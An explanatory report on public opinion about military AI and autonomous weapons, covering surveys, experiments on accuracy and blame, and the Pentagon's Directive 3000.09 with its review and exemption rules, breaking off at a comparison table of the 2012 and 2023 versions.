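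### Agreeing with a rule and accepting an exception

The same respondents also rated their agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. On a seven-point scale, agreement averaged above 6 in seven of the countries, 5.71 in Taiwan and 5.49 in China. Taken literally, that rule forbids the autonomous defence system. Yet respondents in Spain averaged 6.09 for the rule and 4.87 for the system.

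Some of this gap may come from who answered. In Spain, 961 people gave a view on the rule but only 796 rated the system, and people with stronger principled objections were more likely to say that they could not assess military AI. But the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. The rule mentions life and death, while the description of the system mentions "enemy units", which could be tanks or drones rather than soldiers. It is also a defence system, and nothing in the description suggests that a civilian might be nearby. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a mild example, and expect an offensive weapon to provoke more principled opposition.

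Like the Republicans who wanted both AI-controlled weapons and a human decision on every killing, these respondents seem to sincerely support the rule without checking whether each weapon complies with it.

### Who accepts military AI

To find which attitudes go with support, Jungherr and colleagues averaged each person's six ratings into one score. They then fitted a regression, a model that estimates how much the score differs with one attitude while the others stay fixed.

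Attitudes to military AI are most strongly linked to the belief that AI benefits society. Among people who match on everything else in the model, those who rate AI one point more beneficial score 0.45 of a point higher on military AI, on average. The four statements used to measure that belief are about economic growth, government planning, parties' communication with voters and existential threats to humanity, and none mentions the armed forces. Hawkishness, meaning readiness to accept military force as a tool of foreign policy, has the second-strongest link, at 0.17.

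Principled opposition, the rejection of machines making life-and-death decisions however well they perform, has almost no link with the overall score (−0.01). The researchers then ran the model on the autonomous system alone, an analysis they had not preregistered, and found a clear negative link. The table compares the two models. Each figure is the change in support, in points on the seven-point scale, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the attitude.

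| Attitude | All six uses | Autonomous lethal system only |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI benefits society | +0.63 | +0.74 |
| Hawkishness | +0.23 | +0.13 |
| Confidence in international rules and institutions | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Belief that AI is risky | +0.13 | +0.19 |
| Principled opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.02 | −0.17 |

The moral objection that dominates campaigns against "killer robots" shows up in opinion about those weapons, but not in opinion about AI used for satellite analysis or target lists. Even for the autonomous system, support is linked about four times as strongly to optimism about AI as to principled opposition. The researchers joke that experience with smart toasters may matter more than fear of killer robots. That goes a little beyond their evidence, because a single survey can't show that optimism causes support, and they didn't measure anyone's experience with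 household gadgets in their model.

The result Jungherr and colleagues least expected was that people who worried more about job losses, loss of control and threats to humanity were slightly more supportive of military AI, including the autonomous system. They offer two explanations. People who think AI is dangerous may also think their own country would be at risk if it left the technology to its enemies. Or people who rate the risks highly may simply take AI seriously, and so see large benefits as well as large dangers.

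Another possible explanation is that some people habitually choose high numbers. On nearly all the scales, high numbers meant agreement or approval, so this habit would create a positive link between any two measures. It could also help explain why confidence in international institutions was linked to greater support, when the researchers had predicted the opposite, and it would hide part of the negative link with principled opposition. The model includes optimism about AI, which would absorb much of the habit's effect, but probably not all of it.

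Only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI is between countries, and the rest is among people in the same country. Roughly half of the difference between countries disappears once the model accounts for individual attitudes, which suggests that respondents in China and Taiwan rate military AI highly partly because they are more optimistic about AI in general. Relations with the great powers matter slightly. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more were more supportive, but each additional point of distrust was associated with only about 0.05 of a point more support.

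### "Conditionally permissive"

Jungherr and colleagues call public opinion "conditionally permissive". The term builds on "permissive consensus", which political scientists use for a public that leaves its leaders free to act on an issue. Average ratings are nearly all above the midpoint, even for uses that help to kill, but support depends on a human staying involved when AI uses lethal force. They therefore predict that public opinion will constrain governments selectively, most of all over fully autonomous weapons.

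The description fits the first five uses well. It fits the autonomous system less well, because most countries' averages there are only slightly above the midpoint and answers vary widely. The survey also can't show how much human involvement would satisfy the condition, because no item distinguished an officer who studies the evidence from one who taps "approve" every few seconds.

Missing answers are another reason for caution. The share of people who chose "cannot assess" for all six uses was 6.6% in China, 7.2% in Taiwan and 28.5% in France. Older people, women, people with less education, those who saw less benefit in AI and principled opponents of lethal autonomy were more likely to do so. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically for their regressions, but the country averages include only people who gave a rating, so they are probably somewhat too high. For example,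 779 of the 1,000 Americans rated the autonomous system. If the other 221 had given it an average rating of 3, the American average would have been 4.02 instead of 4.31, almost exactly the midpoint.

The ranking of countries is less reliable than the ranking of uses within each country. The researchers tested whether the scale works the same way everywhere, so that a 5 in Taiwan expresses the same approval as a 5 in Britain. The combined score failed this test, and the separate lethal and non-lethal scores barely passed. Translation and national habits in answering surveys can both make people use the scale differently. The samples also represent only adults who use the internet.

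The Chinese result needs particular care, because respondents in a one-party state may hesitate to criticise the armed forces. Some independent evidence agrees with it, though. *Mind over Metal*, a survey experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, found the highest support for autonomous weapons in China, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, a summary by Peace Research Center Prague.

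### The Ipsos polls of 2017 to 2021

The older international evidence comes mostly from three Ipsos polls that asked the same question. Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition it co-founded to seek a ban on autonomous weapons, commissioned the second and third. Ipsos told people that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention". It added that current drones are different because humans select and attack the targets, then asked how people felt about using autonomous weapons in war.

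This question describes an autonomous weapon much more clearly than most of the 2026 American questions. Mentioning a moral review by the UN may have nudged some people towards opposition, but it would have done so in all three polls, so the trend should be reliable.

In January 2017, 56% opposed fully autonomous weapons. In late 2018, 61% across 26 countries were opposed, 22% were in support and 17% were unsure, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019). Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports that the third poll, which covered 28 countries between November 2020 and January 2021, again found 61% opposed. These are averages of national results, so Hungary counts as much as India. The list of countries changed slightly between the first two polls, but that can't explain much of the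 rise, because the three countries Ipsos added (Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands) averaged 61% opposition, the same as the rest.

The table gives results for some of the countries in the 2018 poll. The last column is the remainder.

| Country, 2018 | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| Israel | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Brazil | 36% | 46% | 18% |
| China | 32% | 60% | 8% |
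| United States | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| Great Britain | 21% | 54% | 25% |
| Spain | 19% | 65% | 16% |
| Russia | 18% | 59% | 23% |
| France | 16% | 59% | 25% |
| South Korea | 15% | 74% | 11% |
| Germany | 14% | 72% | 14% |
| Japan | 14% | 48% | 38% |
| Turkey | 12% | 78% | 10% |

Americans were among the less opposed, though a majority was against. India was the clear outlier, with 56% in favour by the third poll. Ipsos warns that its samples in several countries, including India, China, Israel, Russia and Turkey, over-represent richer and better-connected people.

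Campaigners reported these results fairly but chose the stronger numbers. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) puts opposition at 62%, where Ipsos gives 61%. It adds that 75% of people with a firm opinion were opposed, which leaves out everyone who was unsure.

In 2018, 72% of Germans opposed autonomous weapons. In 2026, Germans rated the autonomous defence system 4.15 out of 7 on average, slightly above the midpoint, but they also agreed, at an average of 5.65, that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. Spaniards averaged 4.87 for the system and 5.71 for that statement. In the same survey, people cautiously supported a defence system that destroys enemy units but opposed "lethal autonomous weapon systems". The wording of the questions therefore explains much, and perhaps all, of the apparent fall in opposition since 2018, which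 might otherwise be attributed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The relationship between age and opinion is more likely to have really changed. In the 2020–21 poll, opposition rose with age, from 54% among people under 35 to 69% among those aged 50 to 74. The American pattern in 2017 was similar, with 41% of under-35s in support and 28% of those aged 50 to 64, according to Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*. In 2026 Quinnipiac found the reverse, with Gen Z the most opposed generation to AI target selection. Older people were also more supportive in the nine-country study, by about a tenth of a point per decade of age, after controlling for their other attitudes. The questions differ, but a milder question about target selection seems unlikely to put off young people in particular. More likely, young people now associate "AI" with something they did not associate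 with "autonomous weapons" in 2017.

Another Ipsos poll, for Lex International, questioned 20,025 people in 27 countries in September and October 2024. Its results could help show when the change happened, but Ipsos' announcement, *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024), describes the method and gives no percentages.

Questions about a ban get even larger majorities. In an October 2019 survey commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, YouGov asked people in ten European countries whether their government should work towards an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019) reports that 73% said yes and 13% said no. Swissinfo's *Poll* reports 81% in favour in Ireland, 80% in the Netherlands and 72% in Switzerland. None of the ten governments was working for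 such a ban at the time. Respondents gave up nothing by saying yes, and the question didn't mention whether Russia or China would sign.

### Countries at war or under threat

The evidence is weakest for the countries where it would be most useful. The nine-country study leaves out Ukraine, Russia, Israel, India, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. None of the Ipsos polls between 2017 and 2024 included Ukraine either, although its soldiers rely heavily on drones with some autonomy. Israel's even split, 41% to 41%, dates from 2018, before reports that its army used AI to generate targets in Gaza, so it is a poor guide to what Israelis think now.

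*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a 2025 review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2024 online survey in Japan by Arai and Matsumoto that found growing acceptance of autonomous military technology. In 2018, 38% of Japanese respondents were unsure, so many people had yet to form an opinion. The review also suggests that human oversight may matter less to public acceptance than researchers had thought. However, the nine-country ratings suggest that oversight does matter, because the use that explicitly excluded human intervention ranked last in every country.

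People who live beside a threatening neighbour are not always more accepting of autonomous weapons. Taiwanese respondents gave the autonomous system the highest rating of all. But Finns, whose country shares a long border with Russia and joined NATO only in 2023, rated it lower than Americans did, and much lower than Spaniards, who have no such neighbour.

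## Why people object, and what changes their answer

People who tell pollsters that they oppose autonomous weapons can have different reasons. Principled opponents think a machine should never decide to kill somebody, however well it performs. Conditional opponents may think such weapons would hit too many civilians, and would drop the objection if that changed. Their view can also depend on what an enemy does. A poll that offers only "support" and "oppose" counts both groups together, although better software might win over conditional opponents within a few years without changing the minds of principled ones.

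Suppose that crews flying remote-controlled drones against rocket trucks mistakenly hit a civilian vehicle in ten of every hundred attacks, and that an autonomous drone would do so in five. Opponents of autonomous weapons who would then prefer the autonomous drone were mainly worried about mistakes. Those who would still prefer the crew, despite five more mistaken strikes per hundred attacks, must be objecting to something other than the number of civilian deaths.

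Even this test can mislead. People who stick with the crew may not believe the figure for the drone. People who switch may still hold the principle but think that saving enough lives outweighs it, just as someone who thinks lying is wrong might lie to protect a friend from a murderer. To tell principled from conditional opposition, a researcher would need to vary how much better the machine is, ask people for their reasons, and check whether they believed what they read.

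Strong moral feeling is not a reliable sign that someone would oppose a weapon whatever its results. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) distinguish whether people hold a view with moral conviction from whether they care about the weapon's inherent characteristics or the outcomes of using it, which gives four ways of reasoning. Someone convinced that killing civilians is a grave wrong may for that reason want whichever drone kills fewer of them, so their opposition is both moral and conditional. In two surveys from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common, that opponents reasoned in different ways, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

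When opponents choose their reasons from a list, they pick objections of principle more often than worries about malfunction. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, cites the Ipsos poll of 2020–21, in which about 66% of opponents thought that letting machines make lethal decisions would "cross a moral line" and 53% thought the weapons would be unaccountable. In another survey it cites, 42% of opponents worried about technical malfunctions. But agreeing with a listed reason is easy, and it doesn't show what the same person would do if the principle conflicted with civilians' safety.

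### When another country builds the weapon first

Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults online between 25 April and 5 May 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit concerned with AI and national security. Respondents opposed developing AI-enabled weapons by 48% to 39%, but supported it by 53% to 32% when asked to suppose that other nations were developing them first, according to Vigers and Lall in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. Strong support rose 13 points to 25%, according to Axios.

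Opposition fell by 16 points. If the same people answered both questions, as seems likely, at least a third of the original opponents dropped their objection after hearing about someone else's weapon. They did so even though the American weapon was no more accurate than before and nobody had promised more human control over it.

One conditional question supports few further conclusions. Some of the 32% who still objected might accept a weapon that spared civilians, while some of the 53% might change their minds again after reading about a mistaken strike. The question was also about development, and people can want their country to own a weapon as a deterrent without wanting it used. Gallup reports no question about what people would want if other countries agreed to stop. The method is also a problem, because people who hear a question again with one new fact in it can guess that the fact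 is supposed to matter.

An experiment avoids that last problem by giving the new fact only to some people, chosen at random. *AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) combined such an experiment with a survey of 2,500 Americans. Support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when people learned that rivals were already developing them, and also when they learned that allies were. Fear alone doesn't easily explain the result for allies, since an ally's weapon poses little threat. Perhaps some people take it as a sign that the weapon is becoming normal. News of foreign competition did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield, so wanting to keep up with other countries doesn't seem to make people less willing to accept limits on all countries.

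*Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 survey in which support for developing AI for warfare was 30%, but rose to 45% if adversaries were developing similar weapons. That 15-point rise is close to the 14 points Gallup found seven years later.

Military need also weakens opposition. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) reports survey experiments that put the weapons in context, for example by describing cases in which they would protect American troops. Opposition weakened substantially when autonomous weapons offered more military value than the alternatives, and people were also readier to develop them if other countries were doing so. But in a 2020 survey by Horowitz and colleagues, average support was below the midpoint of 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, both for autonomous weapons in general (2.03) and for using them in a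 mission of high importance to national security (2.31).

### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

In June 2022, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka ran the experiment closest to the test case, with 999 American adults on Prolific, an online survey platform. Participants read about a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. Its commander has intelligence about a suspected training camp in a village and must choose between two drones. A human pilot decides what the remote-controlled drone will hit, while a computer program decides for the autonomous one. Participants said which drone they wanted the commander to use.

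The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of the story, which differed in their information about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

| What participants read | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the size of the risk | 7% |
| The risk is the same for both drones | about 13% |
| The risk is the same, and officers will answer for unlawful killings | no significant change from the same story without the officers |
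| The risk is modestly higher for the remote-controlled drone | about 61% |
| The risk is much higher for the remote-controlled drone | about 66% |

The researchers report the 7% directly. The other percentages are rough conversions from their odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the autonomous drone between groups. Telling people that the risks were equal doubled the odds compared with giving them no information. Telling them that the autonomous drone had a modest advantage made the odds about ten times higher than when the risks were equal. A much larger advantage raised the odds by a further factor of only 1.24, which chance could easily explain.

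About half the participants seem to have wanted a human-piloted drone when the two drones were equally accurate, but would have accepted an autonomous one if it was even modestly better. They apparently cared which drone was safer, but not how much safer.

About a third of participants still chose the human pilot when the autonomous drone was much less likely to hit civilians. They are the most likely to object on principle, but the figure probably doesn't measure principled opposition alone. The researchers checked whether participants remembered the stated risk, but some may have remembered it without believing it. Participants had to pick a drone, so those who opposed the whole strike couldn't say so. The story also didn't include a drone whose software finds targets and waits for a person's approval. Many of those who switched to the autonomous drone might have preferred that option if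 it made as few mistakes.

People's starting beliefs help to explain the 7%. The researchers gave another 300 Americans the story without any risk figures and asked them to estimate the risk for each drone. The average guess was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. Participants who thought the autonomous drone safer were more likely to choose it, but those who thought the risks about equal still tended to prefer the pilot. Opposition in this group therefore reflected both a belief that machines make more mistakes and a preference for a human even when the risks seemed about equal. These guesses date from before the release of ChatGPT, and beliefs about what software can recognise may have changed a lot since.

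Accuracy affects attitudes outside the United States too. *Mind over Metal*, a four-country experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues, also varied what people read about targeting risks, and Peace Research Center Prague reports that responses were similar in all four countries.

### Blame and dignity

Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that nobody could fairly take the blame for a machine's mistakes. People seem to agree, but this makes little difference to which drone they choose. In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka found that 57% thought it harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone than by a remote-controlled one, and 55% thought it harder to assign moral responsibility. Yet people who held these views were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone. In the main experiment, a promise that officers would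 be held accountable for unlawful killings had no significant effect, and participants who explained their choices in their own words rarely mentioned responsibility.

The experiment's one sentence about accountable officers may have been too weak to reassure people, so a working system of accountability could still matter. Blame is also worth studying separately from support, because a citizen could back the use of an autonomous drone and still be outraged at the operator after a mistake, or decide that the operator was hardly to blame because the machine chose the target. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments on a representative sample of the US public that varied the division of work between human and machine. They measured support for using force, trust in the systems and, separately, blame for drone operators when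 a mistake killed civilians.

The argument from human dignity is that a machine which kills people treats them as objects. It is the clearest case of a principled objection, because no improvement in accuracy answers it. To measure this concern, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka surveyed 836 of their participants again a month later, asking whether even terrorists deserve dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an automated execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously than existing methods. People who scored high on these questions were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But the link depended on which version of the story they had read, and many seem to have set the concern aside when the human-piloted drone was even modestly more likely to hit civilians.

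"Dignity" may be the wrong word for what bothers people. In the survey of 1,037 Americans, 71% saw no difference in dignity between death by an autonomous drone and death by a remote-controlled one, though 41% thought that killing by a computer program was less ethical. Some participants wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands" or that computers have no compassion. Some campaigners' concerns also extend to drones with pilots. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) reports that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warned in 2024 that remote platforms can "dehumanize" targets and reduce them "to data points".

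### Familiarity and expertise

Unfamiliarity with AI does not seem to be the main reason people object to autonomous weapons. Horowitz and colleagues surveyed samples of 1,000 Americans in 2018 and 2020. They scored the 2020 sample's familiarity with AI from 0 to 5, based on whether people used it at home or at work, whether they noticed the algorithms behind film and music suggestions, and how well they did on two knowledge questions. Moving from a low to a high score was associated with 9% more support for autonomous vehicles, 10% more for autonomous surgery and 6% more for autonomous cyber defence, but no significant difference in support for autonomous weapons. Average support for autonomous weapons fell from 2.20 in 2018 to 2.03 in 2020.

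The result for weapons is less clear than it looks. One part of the score, using AI at home or at work, was associated with more support for autonomous weapons. Answers to the knowledge questions did not predict attitudes to any of the technologies, and the researchers suspect the questions were too hard. In 2020, "experience with AI" often meant little more than watching what a streaming service recommended.

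More recent surveys suggest that people's general opinion of AI matters more than their knowledge of it. Vigers and Lall report that people who don't use AI are more pessimistic than users about its effect on national security. The strong link with optimism about AI in the nine-country study fits this. Jungherr and colleagues also cite *Public perception of military AI in the context of techno-optimistic society*, a paper on Estonia by Lillemäe, Talves and Wagner (2025), among the studies that connect general attitudes to AI with views of particular uses. Enthusiasm for technology does not necessarily remove the wish for control. In an earlier European study led by the Estonian Military Academy, most civilians would accept self-driving military vehicles only if a human controlled them at all times, according to Research in Estonia's *Most people yet to accept driverless military robots, study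 shows* (2022).

Many AI researchers strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, at least in 2019. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on these weapons, compared with 6% for military logistics. If their own organisation began working on such weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Only 17% of the researchers contacted took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

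Researchers' opposition may not come from their technical knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also asked how much people trusted various institutions to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Researchers working in the United States gave the American armed forces 0.73, while the American public gave them 1.56. Someone who distrusts the military has a reason to refuse to work on its weapons, however accurate they are. The survey predates the war in Ukraine and today's AI models, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think in 2026.

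Soldiers have another kind of expertise. In an American survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, members of the armed forces, veterans and their families opposed autonomous weapons even more than civilians did, according to Good Authority, a political science site. The families of serving personnel were more supportive than the personnel themselves, perhaps because families thought mainly of the danger to their relatives, while the soldiers also thought about working alongside the weapons.

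### Whether the scenarios supply the answer

Carpenter is also the best-known critic of the experiments. Carpenter's survey, published in 2013, asked about autonomous weapons without a scenario and found that about 55% of Americans opposed them. In *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter argued that Horowitz's scenarios led people to weigh costs and benefits and leave out morality. Horowitz described military advantages and asked nothing about unwanted side effects or moral worries. On this view, the experiment measured what it takes to make people depart from their opinion of autonomous weapons, rather than the opinion itself, so it can't refute campaigners who cite public opinion as evidence of the public conscience.

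Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that a question without context is not neutral. People who dislike war or weapons of any kind will say they oppose autonomous weapons too, so their answer does not show what they think about autonomy. Many people also have no settled opinion on something they have never seen, so they answer with whatever comes to mind. The later experiments are better on the first point because they compare an autonomous drone with an armed drone flown by a pilot, and people who dislike both equally have no reason to prefer the piloted one.

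Random assignment answers part of Carpenter's objection. Everyone in the Nigerian experiment read about the same insurgents and the same village, so the story alone cannot explain why 7% of one group and about 61% of another chose the autonomous drone. The difference came from the information they were given about accuracy. Many experiments also use terrorists as targets, and an unsympathetic enemy could inflate approval. *Mind over Metal* tested this and found no significant difference between a terrorist group and an aggressive state, according to Peace Research Center Prague.

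Carpenter's point still applies in another form. None of the five versions in the Nigerian experiment described an autonomous drone that made more mistakes than the pilot, so information about relative accuracy could only favour the drone. Support started at 7%, so bad news could hardly have lowered it much. The participants also received one exact figure from a source they had no reason to doubt. In a real war, the armed forces would publish one error rate, investigators would dispute it, and photographs of the dead would circulate before either side had finished counting. Wording alone can change answers considerably, as Slingshot found when it described the strikes in Iran in the military's own terms. Millar and Moon, in *How to Engage the Public*, raise similar concerns about questions tied to a single application, emotional cues and language that makes robots seem human.

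An experiment could come closer to a fair test by giving some people the case for the weapon, others the case against it, and others both, and by comparing weapons with other machines that make grave decisions. Researchers in Cologne and at Harvard planned a similar experiment for May 2026 with about 1,500 Americans. *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* compares autonomous weapons with AI judges and varies how the decision is governed. If people object to both equally, their objection is to handing grave decisions to machines. If they object only to the weapons, it has more to do with killing.

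The experiments show that many people would change their answer if autonomous weapons proved more accurate than human crews, but they cannot show that the weapons will be. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka point out that greater accuracy is not guaranteed, and until someone demonstrates it, people who object because of accuracy have the same reason to object as before. The researchers also see a risk for campaigners in relying on the argument that the weapons are inaccurate, because it persuades people now but loses its force if the technology improves. They recommend combining it with the moral argument, which persuades fewer people but does not depend on error rates.

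## The United States: "human in the loop" and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

American officials respond to worries about machines killing unsupervised by saying that a human always stays in the loop. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave this answer to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 30 April 2026, after a senator asked whether the Pentagon could still protect civilians, according to PBS's *Hegseth and Caine face 2nd day of questioning on defense budget*. In June a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a story carried by NDTV, that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

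Another official claimed that month that the promise was already in writing. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the official cited Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, as maintaining that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is wrong, because the phrase "in the loop" does not appear in the Directive, which also covers operator-supervised weapons that attack without waiting for anyone's approval. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank analysis, had already corrected the same mistake in 2022.

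Hegseth and the official who spoke to Bloomberg were describing practice, and may well be right. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a briefing for members of Congress, reports no public evidence that the Pentagon uses Claude or any other frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon. Just Security found no reports of American forces using offensive, fully autonomous weapons, though no Pentagon statement rules out their use.

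Still, "critical operational decisions" is a loose phrase. An officer who sends a drone to hunt for rocket trucks has made a critical decision, even if nobody approves the strike that follows. "AI technologies" presumably leaves out automatic guns such as the Phalanx. Practice can also change without announcement, so it matters what the written policy would allow.

### The design standard

The latest public version of the Directive is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, approved that January. It is an order within the department, not a law, and it covers weapons from design to use in war. Its central clause requires designers to make both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used.

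Almost every part of that clause is open to interpretation. The weapon must be designed to allow human judgment, so it can meet the requirement even if its users never exercise any. A commander's judgment counts as well as an operator's, and the commander may have made the relevant decisions hours before the weapon finds a target. The US government called "appropriate" "a flexible term" in a 2018 paper, explaining that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which quotes that paper, adds that human judgment over the use of force means people's broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

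An officer who sends a drone to look for rocket trucks in a certain area for an hour has decided all four of those things. The Directive doesn't settle whether that is enough judgment for a drone that nobody is watching, so the Pentagon's reviewers have to decide.

Another clause requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so "with appropriate care" and in keeping with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution therefore stay with the commander, however much the weapon does by itself.

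### Testing

The testing rules are stricter and more specific than the design standard. Before use, the armed forces must show "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers have to look for unanticipated behavior and confirm that AI software can be reprogrammed quickly with new data. When engineers later change the weapon, they have to check that its safety features still work.

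One of these rules comes closest to requiring a human decision during an attack. A weapon must finish its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get more input from the operator. A weapon that stays within those limits needs no further human input.

The Directive's definitions say that to minimise failures, the armed forces must reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which need not be the lowest possible level. That's reasonable, since any weapon that is fired carries some risk, but the Directive gives no figure for "acceptable".

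The Pentagon may not have enough people to enforce all this. The Directive gives much of the supervision to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The Directive also requires AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical principles for AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of how ten AI projects were applying guidelines that grew out of those principles. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026), an NPR story, reports that officials on four of the ten projects told the GAO their requirements did not align with the guidelines, and officials on three did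 not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. It also reports that the Pentagon unit that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample. It included surveillance and decision-making tools as well as weapons, and some projects were at an early stage. But the Directive requires monitoring of weapons after deployment, so "don't know" is a worrying answer if any of the three officials worked on a weapon.

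### The senior review

Unless it qualifies for an exemption, an autonomous weapon needs additional approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again from a slightly different group before fielding. A working group from across the Pentagon, including lawyers and testers, supports these officials.

| Stage | Who must approve | What they must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps attacks within intended limits and takes account of risks to anyone who is not a target; test plans and a preliminary legal review exist |
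| Before fielding | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Tests under realistic conditions have assessed the weapon's reliability; operators have training and can understand the controls; monitoring is in place; the legal review is complete |

Formal development starts fairly late, after the preliminary design review that ends the technical risk-reduction phase, or at an equivalent milestone in the largest programmes. Engineers can therefore build and test a prototype before any of the officials in the table has looked at it. The definition of fielding is wider and covers any weapon made available for operational use, however it was bought, so a unit cannot avoid the second review by calling a drone in combat a prototype.

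A weapon that has already passed review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. If developers update its software every few weeks, how often it needs a new review depends largely on how the Pentagon interprets "substantially".

Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviewers are. In 2022 Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office in charge of the policy, confirmed that no part of the department had yet sent a weapon through the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Horowitz is also the political scientist behind several of the survey experiments on autonomous weapons. A year later, officials repeatedly declined to tell reporters which weapons were under review or had passed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet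 on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress gets more information, because a law passed for the 2025 budget year requires the secretary to report to the defense committees every year, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review, though they still need ordinary approval, testing and a legal review:

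- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles or staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks, and that target objects only;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed ships, again by targeting objects only;
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

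The Directive also limits how commanders may use an exempt weapon. For example, a commander could not take a ship's missile-defence gun ashore and set it to fire at approaching soldiers without first going to the senior officials.

The first exemption is the weakest point because it depends on intention. A flow chart in the Directive exempts a weapon from the review if officials intend to use it only semi-autonomously, even if its software, like that of Anduril's Altius drones, could carry out a whole attack. Officials must document such a decision before development and before fielding. In wartime, though, a change in settings could let drones that units already have attack without human permission.

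In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary can waive the senior review. The design standard, the testing rules and the law of war still apply, and a law for the 2026 budget year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

None of these clauses bans autonomous weapons or requires a person to approve each attack. The Directive does not even forbid weapons that target people, because the restriction to objects applies only to exempt weapons. Of the four arrangements for attacking the truck, the hardest case is the drone with no radio link and nobody watching. It would be legal under the Directive if it met the tests and the four officials in the table approved it at both stages. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who helped to write its AI policy, similarly told Lee (2026), in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, that such a weapon faces "additional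 technical scrutiny and additional procedural scrutiny". The 72% to 79% of Americans who told pollsters that a human should approve or make the final decision to kill want more than the Directive requires.

### How the 2023 version differs from the 2012 one

The original policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had the same design standard and the same basic structure.

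| Matter | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
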